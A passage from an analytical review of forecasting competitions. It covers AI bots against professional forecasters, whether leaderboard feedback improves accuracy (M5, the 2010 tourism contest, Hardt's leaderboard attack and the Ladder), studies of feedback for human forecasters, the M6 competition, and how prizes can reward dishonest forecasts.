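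A second contest, in 2023, drew 24 teams. They had data up to February 2023 and forecast how many Chinese tourists would visit each of 20 destinations in every month from August 2023 to July 2024. Li and Ruan won the contest for point forecasts, which the organisers scored by MASE, with a method in three steps:

1. They forecast July 2024 from data before 2020, as if the pandemic had not happened, and reduced the figure by a judgement of how far each destination would have recovered.
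2. They estimated June 2023 from flight data and searches on Baidu, the Chinese search engine.
3. They joined the two points with a curve.

For example, suppose pre-2020 data imply 100,000 visitors in July 2024, and the forecasters expect a recovery to 70% of that, or 70,000. If they estimate 31,000 visitors for June 2023, a straight line between the two rises by 3,000 a month and gives 37,000 for August 2023. Li and Ruan averaged several curves and forecasting methods, but the forecast depends heavily on the 70%, which is not in any series of past visitor numbers.

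*A review of the second tourism forecasting competition for post-pandemic recovery* (2026) concludes that combinations generally beat single models and that additional indicators improved accuracy. The competition's 240 outcomes, from 20 destinations over 12 months, are weaker evidence than 240 independent outcomes would be, because they all come from the same recovery. A team that judged the overall pace of Chinese travel correctly would have done well almost everywhere. The review appeared about two years after the last outcome.

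### AI systems against professional forecasters

Contests about events suit a live design because new questions arise all the time and many resolve within weeks. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a $50,000 tournament for AI forecasting programs, or bots, held every four months, and a $1,000 one held every two weeks. Professional forecasters answer some of the same questions in each season of the main tournament.

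Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. This is far too small a gap to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points a year earlier:

| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
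| Fourth quarter 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

No single row shows this pattern. The professionals' lead doubled over the two rounds after the fourth quarter of 2024, when the bots might have seemed to be catching up. The two most recent rounds were both close to a tie, which is better evidence that the bots have caught up than either round would be alone. The gap narrowed further from the first of these rounds to the second, but that could easily be chance.

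Because the questions change each round, scores from different rounds can be compared only if something else stays the same. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that scores on FutureX, a live benchmark with new questions every week, vary noticeably from week to week, so it compares systems mainly within the same week. FutureEval uses professional forecasters as a constant reference. Metaculus also runs major AI models with the same prompt each time, so that a change in their scores reflects the models rather than better instructions.

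The near-tie applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. When Wilson ranked bots and professionals individually, professionals took the first four places.

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, which ranks people and bots together. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), one leading bot came 37th of 551 in summer 2025, and another came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. Both held the same places among entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so nobody who answered fewer finished above them. The Cup rewards persistence, which is easy for a program. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August 2026 bots held five of the top ten places in that summer's Cup. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the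 best people.

Human forecasts are expensive to collect, so some comparisons rely on old ones. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on ForecastBench. But it had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it used a statistical extrapolation to compare them with systems answering newer questions. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

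### Submitting code instead of forecasts

Makridakis and colleagues suggest that organisers of rolling contests run the entrants' code themselves. Running it on data that arrive later can provide many of the benefits of a live contest. If organisers ran each program weekly and let entrants revise it every quarter, a year's contest would yield 52 rounds of forecasts from only four versions of each program. Nobody could adjust a forecast by hand between revisions. Organisers could also limit each program's running time on a standard computer, which would rule out methods too slow for a firm to use.

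Even if the organisers run the code themselves and keep the hidden data on their own computer, an entrant's program may contain a model that was already trained on those data. The organisers must therefore use data from after the deadline. The program must also include the model or call a fixed version of it. Otherwise, a company could update the model during the contest with outcomes that the organisers had not yet scored.

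The design suits tasks that firms automate, such as forecasting thousands of products every week. It would have suited the tourism contest less well, because Li and Ruan had to judge how far Chinese travel to each country would recover. A program could have collected their flight and search data, but they would have had to write that judgement into the code before the later news arrived.

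## Whether leaderboard feedback improves forecasts

Kaggle competitions usually score each submission immediately on a public leaderboard, so entrants can adjust their forecasts many times. They have little chance to do so between rounds when organisers run the entrants' code themselves. Supporters of leaderboard feedback think it makes the winning forecasts more accurate, and their main evidence is a tourism forecasting contest held in 2010.

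### The 2010 tourism contest

Athanasopoulos and three colleagues collected 1,311 tourism series and compared a range of methods on them. Two of the four, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman, then put the same series on Kaggle for anyone to forecast. *The value of feedback in forecasting competitions* (Athanasopoulos and Hyndman, 2011) presented the Kaggle competition as a challenge to the traditional design, in which entrants submit once and wait for the result.

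The contest had two parts. The first opened in August 2010, and a complete entry contained 2,072 forecasts, covering the next four years of each of the 518 yearly series. The second part covered the next eight quarters of the 427 quarterly series and the next 24 months of the 366 monthly series, 12,200 forecasts in all. Its overall winner received 500 Australian dollars and an invitation to describe the method in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, so few people probably entered for the money.

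According to KDnuggets' *Kaggle competitions* (2010), 21 teams in the first part beat the best method from the organisers' earlier study. That is impressive, because the earlier study had found naive forecasts hard to beat on yearly data. Lee Baker won the first part. Baker and Howard (2011) report in *Winning methods for forecasting tourism time series* that their team also had the second-lowest MASE in the second part. The team probably has some skill, since it did so well on two different sets of series.

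Athanasopoulos and Hyndman concluded that feedback significantly improves forecast accuracy. Makridakis and colleagues cite this result when they credit public leaderboards with encouraging competition and innovation, and Hyndman cites it in his history of forecasting competitions.

### Other explanations

Every team in the tourism contest could see the leaderboard. No comparison group forecast the same series without feedback, so the contest does not show that feedback was the reason for the teams' good accuracy.

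The number of attempts could also explain the contest's better scores. In the earlier study, four researchers tried a limited set of methods, while the contest let many people submit repeatedly. Another Kaggle contest of that time, on predicting chess results, had drawn more than 1,600 submissions by its halfway point. If nobody learned anything during a contest, and each submission's MASE were a random draw with an average of 2.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the best score would still be about 2.22 after 10 submissions, 2.17 after 100 and 2.14 after 1,000.

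This makes charts of a contest's progress hard to interpret. Anthony Goldbloom, then Kaggle's chief executive, showed one for the tourism contest in a 2011 talk, *Predictive modeling competitions*. It compares the forecast error from 9 August to the end of the contest with the error of the existing model. If such a chart follows the leading score, the line can only fall or stay level, whatever the entrants learn. In explaining why contests work, Goldbloom stressed the size of Kaggle's user base and the variety of techniques its members apply, which would help even if nobody saw a score until the end.

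Entrants could also start with the methods that had already done best on these series if they had read the version of the study that Athanasopoulos and colleagues circulated in 2008.

Feedback could improve a team's scores in several ways. The team might learn that a flatter trend suits the data, or notice from a terrible score that its program has a bug. It might work longer on the problem because a rival has overtaken it. Or it might fit its forecasts to the visible part of the answers, which would improve only its leaderboard score. Hyndman attributes the better results to competition between teams, while Makridakis and colleagues mention both rivalry and the chance to revise. The cause matters to organisers because a rough ranking would be enough to encourage rivalry, whereas scores that teams learn from have to be precise and come from data that resemble the final test.

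A controlled comparison would assign teams at random to three groups:

| Group | Sees its own scores | Sees rivals' scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | No |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes |

Every team would have the same maximum number of submissions, and the organiser would compare the groups only on data for which no team had received a score. The difference between groups A and B would measure the effect of knowing one's own score, and the difference between B and C would measure the effect of rivalry. The analysis would have to include teams that gave up, because seeing a low rank may drive weak teams away and make the remaining teams look better on average.

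The tourism contest was probably too small for such an experiment. If teams' final errors have a standard deviation of 10% of the average error, detecting a 3% difference between two groups with the usual 80% chance takes about 174 teams in each, or more than 500 for all three. M5, with 5,507 teams, could easily have included one, though the organisers would still have needed to stop teams in group A from getting scores from friends in group B.

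### How a score can rise when nothing improves

A participant who knows nothing about the subject can raise their score a lot by tuning to the leaderboard. Suppose a contest asks yes-or-no questions, and the public leaderboard scores five of them. The participant submits random answers many times, keeps three sets that each scored three out of five, and then gives each question the answer that most of those three sets gave.

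| Question | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Majority | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | No | No |

A majority vote among the kept sets gets four out of five questions right. The participant kept each set because it was right slightly more often than chance on these particular questions, and combining several such sets strengthens that small advantage.

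The effect is large when there are many submissions. With 100 public questions and 101 random sets of answers, a typical set scores between 45 and 55. The participant keeps the sets that score above 50 and reverses every answer in the others, which turns a score of 46 into 54. The sets are then right on about 54% of the public questions on average, and their majority vote is right on about 79%. On the private questions, the vote is right half the time.

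The computer scientist Moritz Hardt described this attack in a 2015 blog post, "Competing in a data science contest without reading the data". Hardt tried a version of it on the Heritage Health Prize, a Kaggle contest with a $3 million prize for predicting hospital stays. About 700 submissions were enough to climb from around 150th place to around sixth on the public leaderboard.

Scores for numerical forecasts can reveal even more. Suppose a leaderboard shows the mean squared error over 1,000 values, and a participant changes a single forecast from 0 to 1. If the actual value is $y$, the total squared error changes by

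$$(y-1)^2 - y^2 = 1 - 2y$$

If the displayed score falls by 0.013, the total has fallen by 13, so $1 - 2y = -13$ and the actual value is 7. The participant can repeat this for other values, as long as the leaderboard shows enough decimal places.

Few entrants do anything so deliberate, but a team that tries 50 settings of an ordinary model and keeps the one with the best public score is also selecting partly on luck. The private leaderboard keeps this luck out of the final ranking, but the team may still choose a worse model than it would have without the feedback.

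### The Ladder

Avrim Blum and Hardt proposed a remedy in "The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" (2015). Their algorithm shows a team a new score only if the submission beats the team's best displayed score by more than a set step, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of 0.01, a team that submits five times would see this:

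| Submission | Actual error on the public data | Score the Ladder shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.516 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.507 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.511 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.493 | 0.49 |

The second submission was slightly better than the first and the fourth slightly worse than the third, but the team cannot tell. Hiding these small differences defeats the attack with random answers, which depends on knowing whether each set did slightly better or worse than chance. In the example with 100 questions and a step of ten percentage points, fewer than one random set in fifty would change a displayed score of 50%.

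Blum and Hardt proved a limit on how far the displayed score can stray from the true error of the team's best submission. With $k$ submissions and $n$ public test cases, and a suitable step, the gap is at most proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

This limit depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm. With 10,000 test cases, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises it by about 10%. On an ordinary leaderboard, the same increase would raise the random attack's false gain from about 3 percentage points to about 29.

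They also ran the real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality through the Ladder and got a leaderboard close to the original. But the Ladder also withholds feedback from honest teams. If a team makes several real improvements, each smaller than the step, its score doesn't change until they add up to a full step. If teams learn mainly from small changes in their scores, the Ladder removes some of the benefit that Athanasopoulos and Hyndman claimed for feedback.

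The proof also assumes that the public test cases are independent draws from the same source as the final test cases. Forecasting contests usually break this assumption because the final outcomes come from a later period.

### Public and private rankings in 120 contests

Entrants could tune to leaderboards this way, but the evidence suggests that this rarely does much harm. In "A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning", Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They found little evidence that entrants had fitted their models to the public data, which would have made their private scores clearly worse. Most submissions scored about the same on both sets, and the larger gaps tended to occur where the test sets were small or where the public and private data differed in kind.

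One likely reason is that most entrants build models that could work on any data of the same type, and use the leaderboard to choose among them. Luck can raise a score much less when entrants choose among a few hundred sensible models than when they assemble an answer from random guesses.

The result applies only partly to forecasting. Roelofs and colleagues studied classification contests, in which models do tasks such as deciding what a photograph shows. Organisers of those contests usually split the test cases at random, so a model that does well on one part should do well on the other. If a forecasting contest scores May on the public leaderboard and June on the private one, the public leaderboard can mislead entrants even if nobody has overfitted, because a model can be better for May and worse for June.

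Suppose a retailer sells 104 units a day in the public month, and a team's model forecasts 100. The team multiplies its forecasts by 1.04 and its public score improves. In the final month sales average 98. The original forecast would have missed by 2, and the adjusted one misses by 6. The Ladder wouldn't help here, because the gain in the public month was real.

Newer evidence on leaderboards mostly concerns language models. In "The Leaderboard Illusion" (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. They found that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the result they liked, and that Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. The top score among many versions is partly due to luck,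 as it is for methods tuned to old contests. A live forecasting benchmark would have the same weakness if it let developers enter many versions and withdraw the poor ones.

### The exchange over M4

When Makridakis announced M4 in 2017, Hyndman was disappointed that entrants apparently could not submit several times and follow their progress on a leaderboard. He cited his paper with Athanasopoulos as evidence that doing so "seems to lead to much better results".

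Makridakis replied on Hyndman's blog that he and his colleagues had discussed asking for repeated forecasts of real-time data, such as share and oil prices, but had decided against it. They wanted to avoid needless complexity and keep the contest open to people who could not take part full-time. He added that he hoped to run M5 with Kaggle.

The reply addresses a different proposal from Hyndman's. Repeated real-time rounds exclude people who cannot return each time, but a leaderboard on fixed past data would let someone with one free weekend submit once and stop. Part-time entrants would be at a disadvantage against rivals who could test hundreds of ideas, but they could still take part. Makridakis's point about complexity is more persuasive, because M4 would have needed a website that could score up to 1.28 million numbers per submission, and the organisers would have had to hold back extra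 data for the leaderboard.

M5 ran on Kaggle, and its winner beat the main benchmark by a larger margin than M4's winner did. The larger margin is not evidence that leaderboards improve forecasts, because M5 differed from M4 in many other ways, such as having about a hundred times as many teams.

### What the leaderboard did in M5

The M5 competition separated leaderboard feedback from the final test more strictly than most Kaggle contests do. From 3 March to 31 May 2020, teams could submit up to five times a day, or about 450 times in total, and see their scores on the 28 days from 25 April to 22 May 2016. On 1 June the organisers published the actual sales for those days so that teams could add them to their training data. Teams then had until 30 June to forecast the next 28 days, with no leaderboard.

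Makridakis and colleagues warned that teams should use the leaderboard to assess their methods and not to optimise settings, but many teams did optimise on it. Participants noticed that multiplying their forecasts by a factor above 1 improved the public score, much as in the retailer's example, but in the final period a factor below 1 worked better. The runner-up, Matthias Anderer, adjusted his forecasts to match separate forecasts of the totals, so his adjustments did not depend on the leaderboard.

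Ma and Fildes's later tests show that results from that one month could be badly misleading. Their test window starting on 25 April was exactly the leaderboard period. In that window the recursive model, which forecasts one day at a time, scored far better than the direct model, so a team with both would have had good reason to choose the recursive one. But in the final period the direct model did much better, and its score would have won the contest.

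Each team had to pick one submission for the final ranking. If it picked none, Kaggle used the one with the best leaderboard score. The choice cost many teams dearly:

| Benchmark | Teams whose chosen entry beat it | Teams whose best entry would have beaten it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2,666 (48.4%) | 3,510 (63.7%) |
| Seasonal naive | 1,972 (35.8%) | 2,685 (48.8%) |
| Exponential smoothing | 415 (7.5%) | 672 (12.2%) |

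So 257 teams had made a submission that beat exponential smoothing but chose a different one as their final entry. The organisers think misleading validation scores were probably to blame, and that is likely part of the explanation. But the right-hand column also makes the teams look better than they were, because it uses each team's best submission, picked after the results were known. A team with twenty submissions had twenty chances to get lucky, and nobody could have known in advance which one to choose.

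Many teams also stopped too early to use the sales data published on 1 June. Of the 5,507 teams, 2,939 submitted only while the leaderboard was running, 1,434 submitted in both phases, and 1,134 joined after the leaderboard had closed. About 78% of the 88,136 submissions came in during the leaderboard phase. This suggests that the leaderboard attracted effort, as its supporters say, although that phase also lasted three times as long as the final one.

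The most successful teams relied on their own tests for feedback. Anderer tested his models on the last four 28-day windows of the published data. Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong, who came third, used fourteen windows, covering more than a year, and Masanori Miyahara, who came fourth, used five. The M5 leaderboard covered only one window, so a team with a good testing procedure had little reason to trust the leaderboard over its own results.

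In the tourism contest, by contrast, teams could not easily measure their own accuracy because many series were short. Half of the yearly series had 23 observations or fewer, and the shortest had seven. Holding back four years from a series of seven leaves three to learn from, so the organisers' score gave teams information they could not get otherwise. Leaderboard feedback may therefore have helped in 2010 and added little in 2020. Feedback is most useful when histories are short, but the public score then rests on few outcomes per series, and the final years are most likely to differ from the past.

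## Whether feedback over many rounds improves human forecasters

A Kaggle entrant who sees a poor score can forecast the same days again. Most people who forecast for a living cannot. A sales manager forecasts October, learns the result in November and then has to forecast December, so the feedback helps only if it teaches something that still holds for new data. Legerstee and Franses (2011), in *Do experts’ SKU forecasts improve after feedback?*, draw this contrast between the 2010 tourism contest and ordinary forecasting work. (SKU stands for stock keeping unit, a single product in a particular size or pack.)

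### Four kinds of feedback

Legerstee and Franses distinguish four kinds of feedback. The examples here are for a manager who forecasts sales:

| Kind | What the forecaster learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What happened | "You forecast 120 and we sold 90." |
| Performance | How accurate past forecasts were | "Your average error this year was 25%." |
| Cognitive process | How the forecaster reaches a judgement | "You raise the program's forecast too often." |
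| Task properties | Facts about the thing to forecast | "December sales are usually 40% above average." |

Outcome feedback is the most common kind, because most forecasters eventually see the result, but reviewers of the research have found it the least effective. From a single result, forecasters can't separate their own mistake from chance or tell what to change. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, give the example of someone who forecast a student's exam mark too high. The actual mark doesn't show whether the forecaster gave too much weight to earlier marks or too little to absences.

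Facts about the task have usually helped forecasters most, but some researchers do not count them as feedback because forecasters receive them before making the forecast.

### Laboratory experiments

Performance feedback can cover several abilities, because a Brier score combines them. If a forecaster answers $N$ questions and gives the probability $p_k$ on $n_k$ of them, the average score is

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{variability}}$$

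Here $o_k$ is the share of those $n_k$ events that happened, and $\bar{o}$ is the share across all questions. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. Discrimination is the ability to tell events that will happen from those that will not.

Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to ten events, of which six happen, and 10% to ten others, of which four happen. The calibration error is 0.09, the discrimination is 0.01 and the variability is 0.25, so the score is 0.25 + 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.33. That is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. If the forecaster learns to answer 60% and 40% instead, the calibration error disappears and the score falls to 0.24, although the forecaster knows no more about the events than before.

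*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) tested whether feedback improves people's probability forecasts. Subjects forecast the winners of 55 college football games in each of four weekly sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Those who received feedback on their calibration became better calibrated, but all of the improvement came between the second and third sessions. Feedback on outcomes alone had very little effect, and feedback on discrimination had little more. Every group received some feedback, so the experiment cannot show how much people would have improved through practice alone.

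In 1980, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions and discussed each person's calibration after every session. Most of the improvement came right after the first session.

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, added a group without feedback. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each came from the later of two periods. They then assigned the students at random to three groups. One group received a personal graph of their calibration and a few minutes of advice, another heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and the third did an unrelated task. All of them then judged 100 new slides. These are the results for the difficult half of the slides, where overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage correct:

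| Group | Overconfidence, points | Correct answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration graph | 18.8 → 10.6 | 56% → 58% | 0.293 → 0.259 |
| Art lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 57% → 71% | 0.287 → 0.233 |
| Neither | 18.8 → 16.8 | 58% → 60% | 0.286 → 0.273 |

The graph reduced students' overconfidence but taught them nothing about art. The lecture taught them about art but did not reduce their overconfidence, and on the easier slides it raised overconfidence from 4 points to 11. On the difficult slides, only the lecture improved the Brier score significantly more than doing nothing.

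When people forecast real events, their scores can change between rounds because some weeks are harder to forecast than others. Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995), in *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices*, asked 68 business students to forecast 34 Istanbul shares in each of four weeks by spreading probability over six ranges of price change. Calibration improved in all three feedback groups, including the one that saw only the closing prices. But a forecaster who gave every range the same probability each week would also have seen their calibration error fall, from 0.079 to 0.057. The error of the group that saw only prices fell by about the same amount, from 0.061 to 0.035, so that group may have learned nothing.

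The evidence for detailed performance feedback is better. Of the students who received it, 12% beat the equal-probability forecaster on the overall score in the first week and 56% did in the last week. The three groups differed significantly on that score only in the last week.

Niu and Harvey tested outcome feedback against no feedback. They showed 87 people ten years of inflation figures for each of 20 unnamed countries and asked them for the 2019 rate. One group saw the correct answer after each of the first ten countries but not after the last ten, and the other group never saw the answers. Over the first ten countries, people without feedback overestimated inflation by 0.39 percentage points on average, and those with feedback by 0.20. Most of the difference remained after the feedback stopped, so Niu and Harvey concluded that people had learned something and were not just trying harder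 because they would see the result.

However, feedback did not make the forecasts more accurate. It reduced their bias but made them more erratic, and the average absolute error was about 0.88 points in both groups. Niu and Harvey suggest that seeing the outcomes made people think inflation was more volatile, and that people tried to imitate this volatility in their forecasts. The smaller bias may also partly reflect what people learned about 2019 in particular. All 20 forecasts were for that year, so the first ten answers could have shown that inflation was generally lower than people expected.

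In a second experiment, more frequent feedback did not help more. This fits the sudden improvements in the studies of calibration, and suggests that people can learn quickly that their forecasts are too confident or too high. If so, forecasters in a contest with twelve rounds would learn most of this from their scores in the first few.

The weakness of these studies is that most subjects were students or paid volunteers who answered similar questions over a short time. Önkal and Muradoğlu cite field studies in which calibration feedback also helped weather forecasters. Weather forecasters' feedback is unusually informative because they learn the outcomes within days and face similar questions repeatedly.

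### Managers who adjust a program's forecasts

Legerstee and Franses studied 21 managers in 21 countries who forecast sales for a large pharmaceutical company. The managers received monthly sales forecasts from a version of ForecastPro, changed them as they saw fit and submitted the result. Part of their bonus depended on accuracy. In earlier work, the researchers had found that the managers changed the forecasts too much, usually upwards, and that the changed forecasts were no better than the program's and often much worse.

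In August and September 2007 the managers attended a presentation at headquarters. They saw statistics on how they adjusted forecasts and how accurate they were, and they learned more about how the program worked. Legerstee and Franses compared 8,411 forecasts from before the presentation with 1,941 from the three months after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts the managers changed | 99.7% | 98.4% |
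| Forecasts they raised | 57.1% | 53.6% |
| Average size of change, relative to the program's forecast | 27.5% | 20.2% |
| Managers' average error minus the program's, in units | +9.7 | −69.9 |
| The same difference, relative to actual sales | +1.8% | +0.2% |

The managers clearly changed their behaviour, though only a little. The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests when it calls the improvement substantial. When accuracy is measured in units, so that products with large sales count most, the gain just misses the 5% significance threshold (p = 0.066). When it is measured relative to sales, the gain is well within the range of chance (p = 0.289), and the managers were still slightly less accurate than the program.

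Managers who most reduced the size of their changes to forecasts also improved most, partly for an arithmetic reason. If a manager raises a forecast of 100 to 400 and the company sells 100, the change and the extra error are both 300%, so avoiding one such mistake lowers the average change and the average error equally. Before the presentation, the size of one manager's changes had a standard deviation of more than 900%.

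Because the managers received feedback and training together, nobody can tell which mattered. Managers may have changed fewer forecasts because they saw that their changes did harm, because they came to trust a program they now understood, or because headquarters was watching. The company also had no control group of managers who missed the presentation. The "after" period covers only October to December, while the "before" period covers a full year, so the season could explain some of the difference. Another company bought the firm in 2008 and many of the managers left, so nobody can check whether the gains lasted.

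The company could have separated these explanations by inviting half the countries in September and the other half in January, and by giving some managers only the training and others only the feedback.

### The IARPA tournaments

IARPA, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament on world events from 2011 to 2015. University teams recruited volunteers to answer questions such as whether a leader would leave office by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, forecast better than its rivals, according to *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*. Tetlock had earlier collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts and found that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing.

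Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers in the tournament to receive training in probability or none, and to work alone or in teams that shared information. In a 2014 paper on the first two years, they reported that training and teamwork each improved both calibration and discrimination. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), by Welton Chang and colleagues, covers all four years. The training took less than an hour, and trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than untrained forecasters' scores.

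Chang and colleagues criticised earlier training studies for using poorly motivated students, one-off tasks that left no time to learn, and training sessions as short as 10 to 15 minutes. Their own training was also short, but the volunteers then applied it to varied questions for months.

Because the experiments assigned training and team membership at random, they provide good evidence that both helped. They do not show the separate effects of practice and scores. Volunteers who practised more were also more accurate, but they chose how much to practise, and keener or abler people may have practised more. The tournament gave forecasters in every group their Brier scores as questions closed, so there was no comparison group without scores.

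The project also placed the most accurate 2% of the first year's forecasters in elite teams, where they continued to do very well. Mellers and colleagues counted these teams as a further reason for the project's success. The elite teams did not test the effect of feedback, because the organisers had chosen their members for ability and had also given them new teammates.

Scores can improve a group's forecasts even if nobody learns from them, because the organiser can use them to decide whom to trust. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* examined this in a later IARPA contest, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. While forecasters had short records, psychological tests helped predict who would do well. As records grew, past accuracy became the better predictor, and the researchers could use it to give good forecasters more weight in the group's average. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023)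 therefore defines skill as strong results over many questions, since luck affects these less.

### Rounds of feedback in M2 and M6

M2 was the first of the M competitions to give entrants feedback. Entrants forecast, received updated figures and forecast again. *The M6 forecasting competition* describes three phases in M2, with an analysis of the entrants' forecasts provided before the last. With 29 series and five human forecasters, M2 was too small to measure a modest improvement. The organisers also disguised the companies' data by multiplying them by hidden factors, which made it harder for entrants to use what they knew.

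M6 offered far more feedback. In each of its twelve rounds, teams gave the probability that each of the 100 assets would rank in each fifth by return. They also made investment decisions, which could include bets on prices falling. A public website updated everyone's scores daily.

The organisers scored forecasts by the ranked probability score, a relative of the Brier score that penalises near misses less:

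$$\text{RPS} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}(O_j - F_j)^2$$

$F_j$ is the total probability given to the lowest $j$ fifths, and $O_j$ is 1 if the asset finished in one of them and 0 if not. The benchmark gave each fifth a probability of 20%. It scores 0.24 for an asset that finishes in the top or bottom fifth, 0.12 for one in the second or fourth, and 0.08 for one in the middle. The average over the five fifths is 0.16. The investment score was a portfolio's total return divided by the standard deviation of its daily returns, and the investment benchmark put equal amounts in all 100 assets.

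Of the 163 teams that entered at the start, 38 beat the forecasting benchmark, 47 beat the investment benchmark and 11 beat both. Among those 11, the largest improvement in forecasting was 2.2%. Across all teams that submitted their own forecasts, the correlation between forecasting and investment scores was 0.04. By the end, 58% of competitors had lost money, while the investment benchmark had gained 0.5%, according to Schneider, Rankin and colleagues (2024).

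The organisers' monthly figures give little sign that the average team learned to invest better. It lost less than the benchmark in the four rounds when the benchmark fell clearly, and earned less in the other eight, including the last four. A team that always kept part of its money out of the market would show the same pattern. But these averages include portfolios that teams had stopped updating, which could hide learning among active teams.

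Investment scores were also too noisy to teach much. Suppose a skilled team expects to earn 1% a round, with a daily standard deviation of 0.8%. Its expected score over 20 trading days is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, but chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. Over all twelve rounds, the expected score is 15 and the standard deviation is 15.5, so a full year of feedback could easily mislead the team about its skill. *M6 Investment Challenge* (2024) found too little evidence that the best results exceeded what luck would produce among so many teams. Schneider and colleagues tried copying the competitors with the best recent results and those with the worst, and found it hard to identify skill.

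Forecasting feedback was more informative, because each round scored 100 assets, but even the 38 teams that beat the benchmark were overconfident. Outcomes they gave a probability above about 30% happened less often than they predicted. The organisers' analysis pooled all twelve rounds, so it does not show whether overconfidence shrank over the year. The website showed teams their scores but not a graph of their calibration, the kind of feedback that had worked in the laboratory.

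### Persistence in M6

M6 received 163 new submissions in the first round, 112 in the second and 63 in the last. Only 26 of the original 163 teams made a new submission in every round, and 39 submitted just once.

As with leaderboards, the average can improve simply because weaker teams give up. M6 kept these teams in its ranking by carrying their last submissions forward, but the ranking then compared new forecasts with old ones. In the last round, 42.5% of the entries were more than six months old.

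All five winners of the forecasting prizes updated their entries in every round, as did four of the five investment winners. If updating had nothing to do with winning, the chance that all five forecasting winners would come from the 26 teams that updated every round would be about 1 in 14,000. At least 14 of the 26 won none of the main prizes, which contradicts the organisers' conclusion that active participation is sufficient, but not necessary, for winning.

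Across all the teams, the number of submissions hardly correlated with performance. The benchmark, which forecast 20% for everything, helps to explain this. A team could match it by submitting once in the first round and never returning, and that entry would have beaten 100 of the 163 teams. Forecasts from 25 teams were identical to the benchmark. Beating it took effort, but many teams that also put in effort scored worse than the benchmark.

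The winners' persistence is therefore weak evidence of learning. Able and committed teams were probably more likely from the start to continue, and teams near the top of the daily ranking had more reason to return than those near the bottom. Changing strategy did not reliably help. The organisers found a correlation of −0.1 between the number of strategy changes and the investment score, although the investment winner changed strategy eight times.

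Kaltsounis, Theodorou and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the effect of engagement and consistency*, identified three types of engagement and checked whether each team's investment result for the year reflected its monthly results or was decided by a few extreme months. They concluded that consistency mattered more than engagement for making profitable investments, though regular updates and luck gave many teams an advantage. Consistency here describes a team's results, so a team cannot simply decide to be consistent.

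A more direct test of learning would take the 26 teams that submitted in every round and compare each team's lead over the forecasting benchmark in the first six rounds with its lead in the last six. Comparing each team with itself removes the effect of weaker teams leaving. But teams that started well by luck were more likely to stay, and their lead would tend to shrink later, so the test could understate what they had learned.

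## How prizes can reward dishonest forecasts

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probabilities they believe. But most contests pay only the few entrants who finish on top, and a forecaster can improve their chance of winning a prize by reporting a probability they do not believe.

Suppose an event has a 60% chance and the best Brier score wins a single prize, with ties broken by lot. Two of the three entrants say 60%. The third can join them or say something else:

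| Third entrant says | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score | Chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 33% |
| 61% | 0.152 | 0.372 | 0.2401 | 60% |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 60% |

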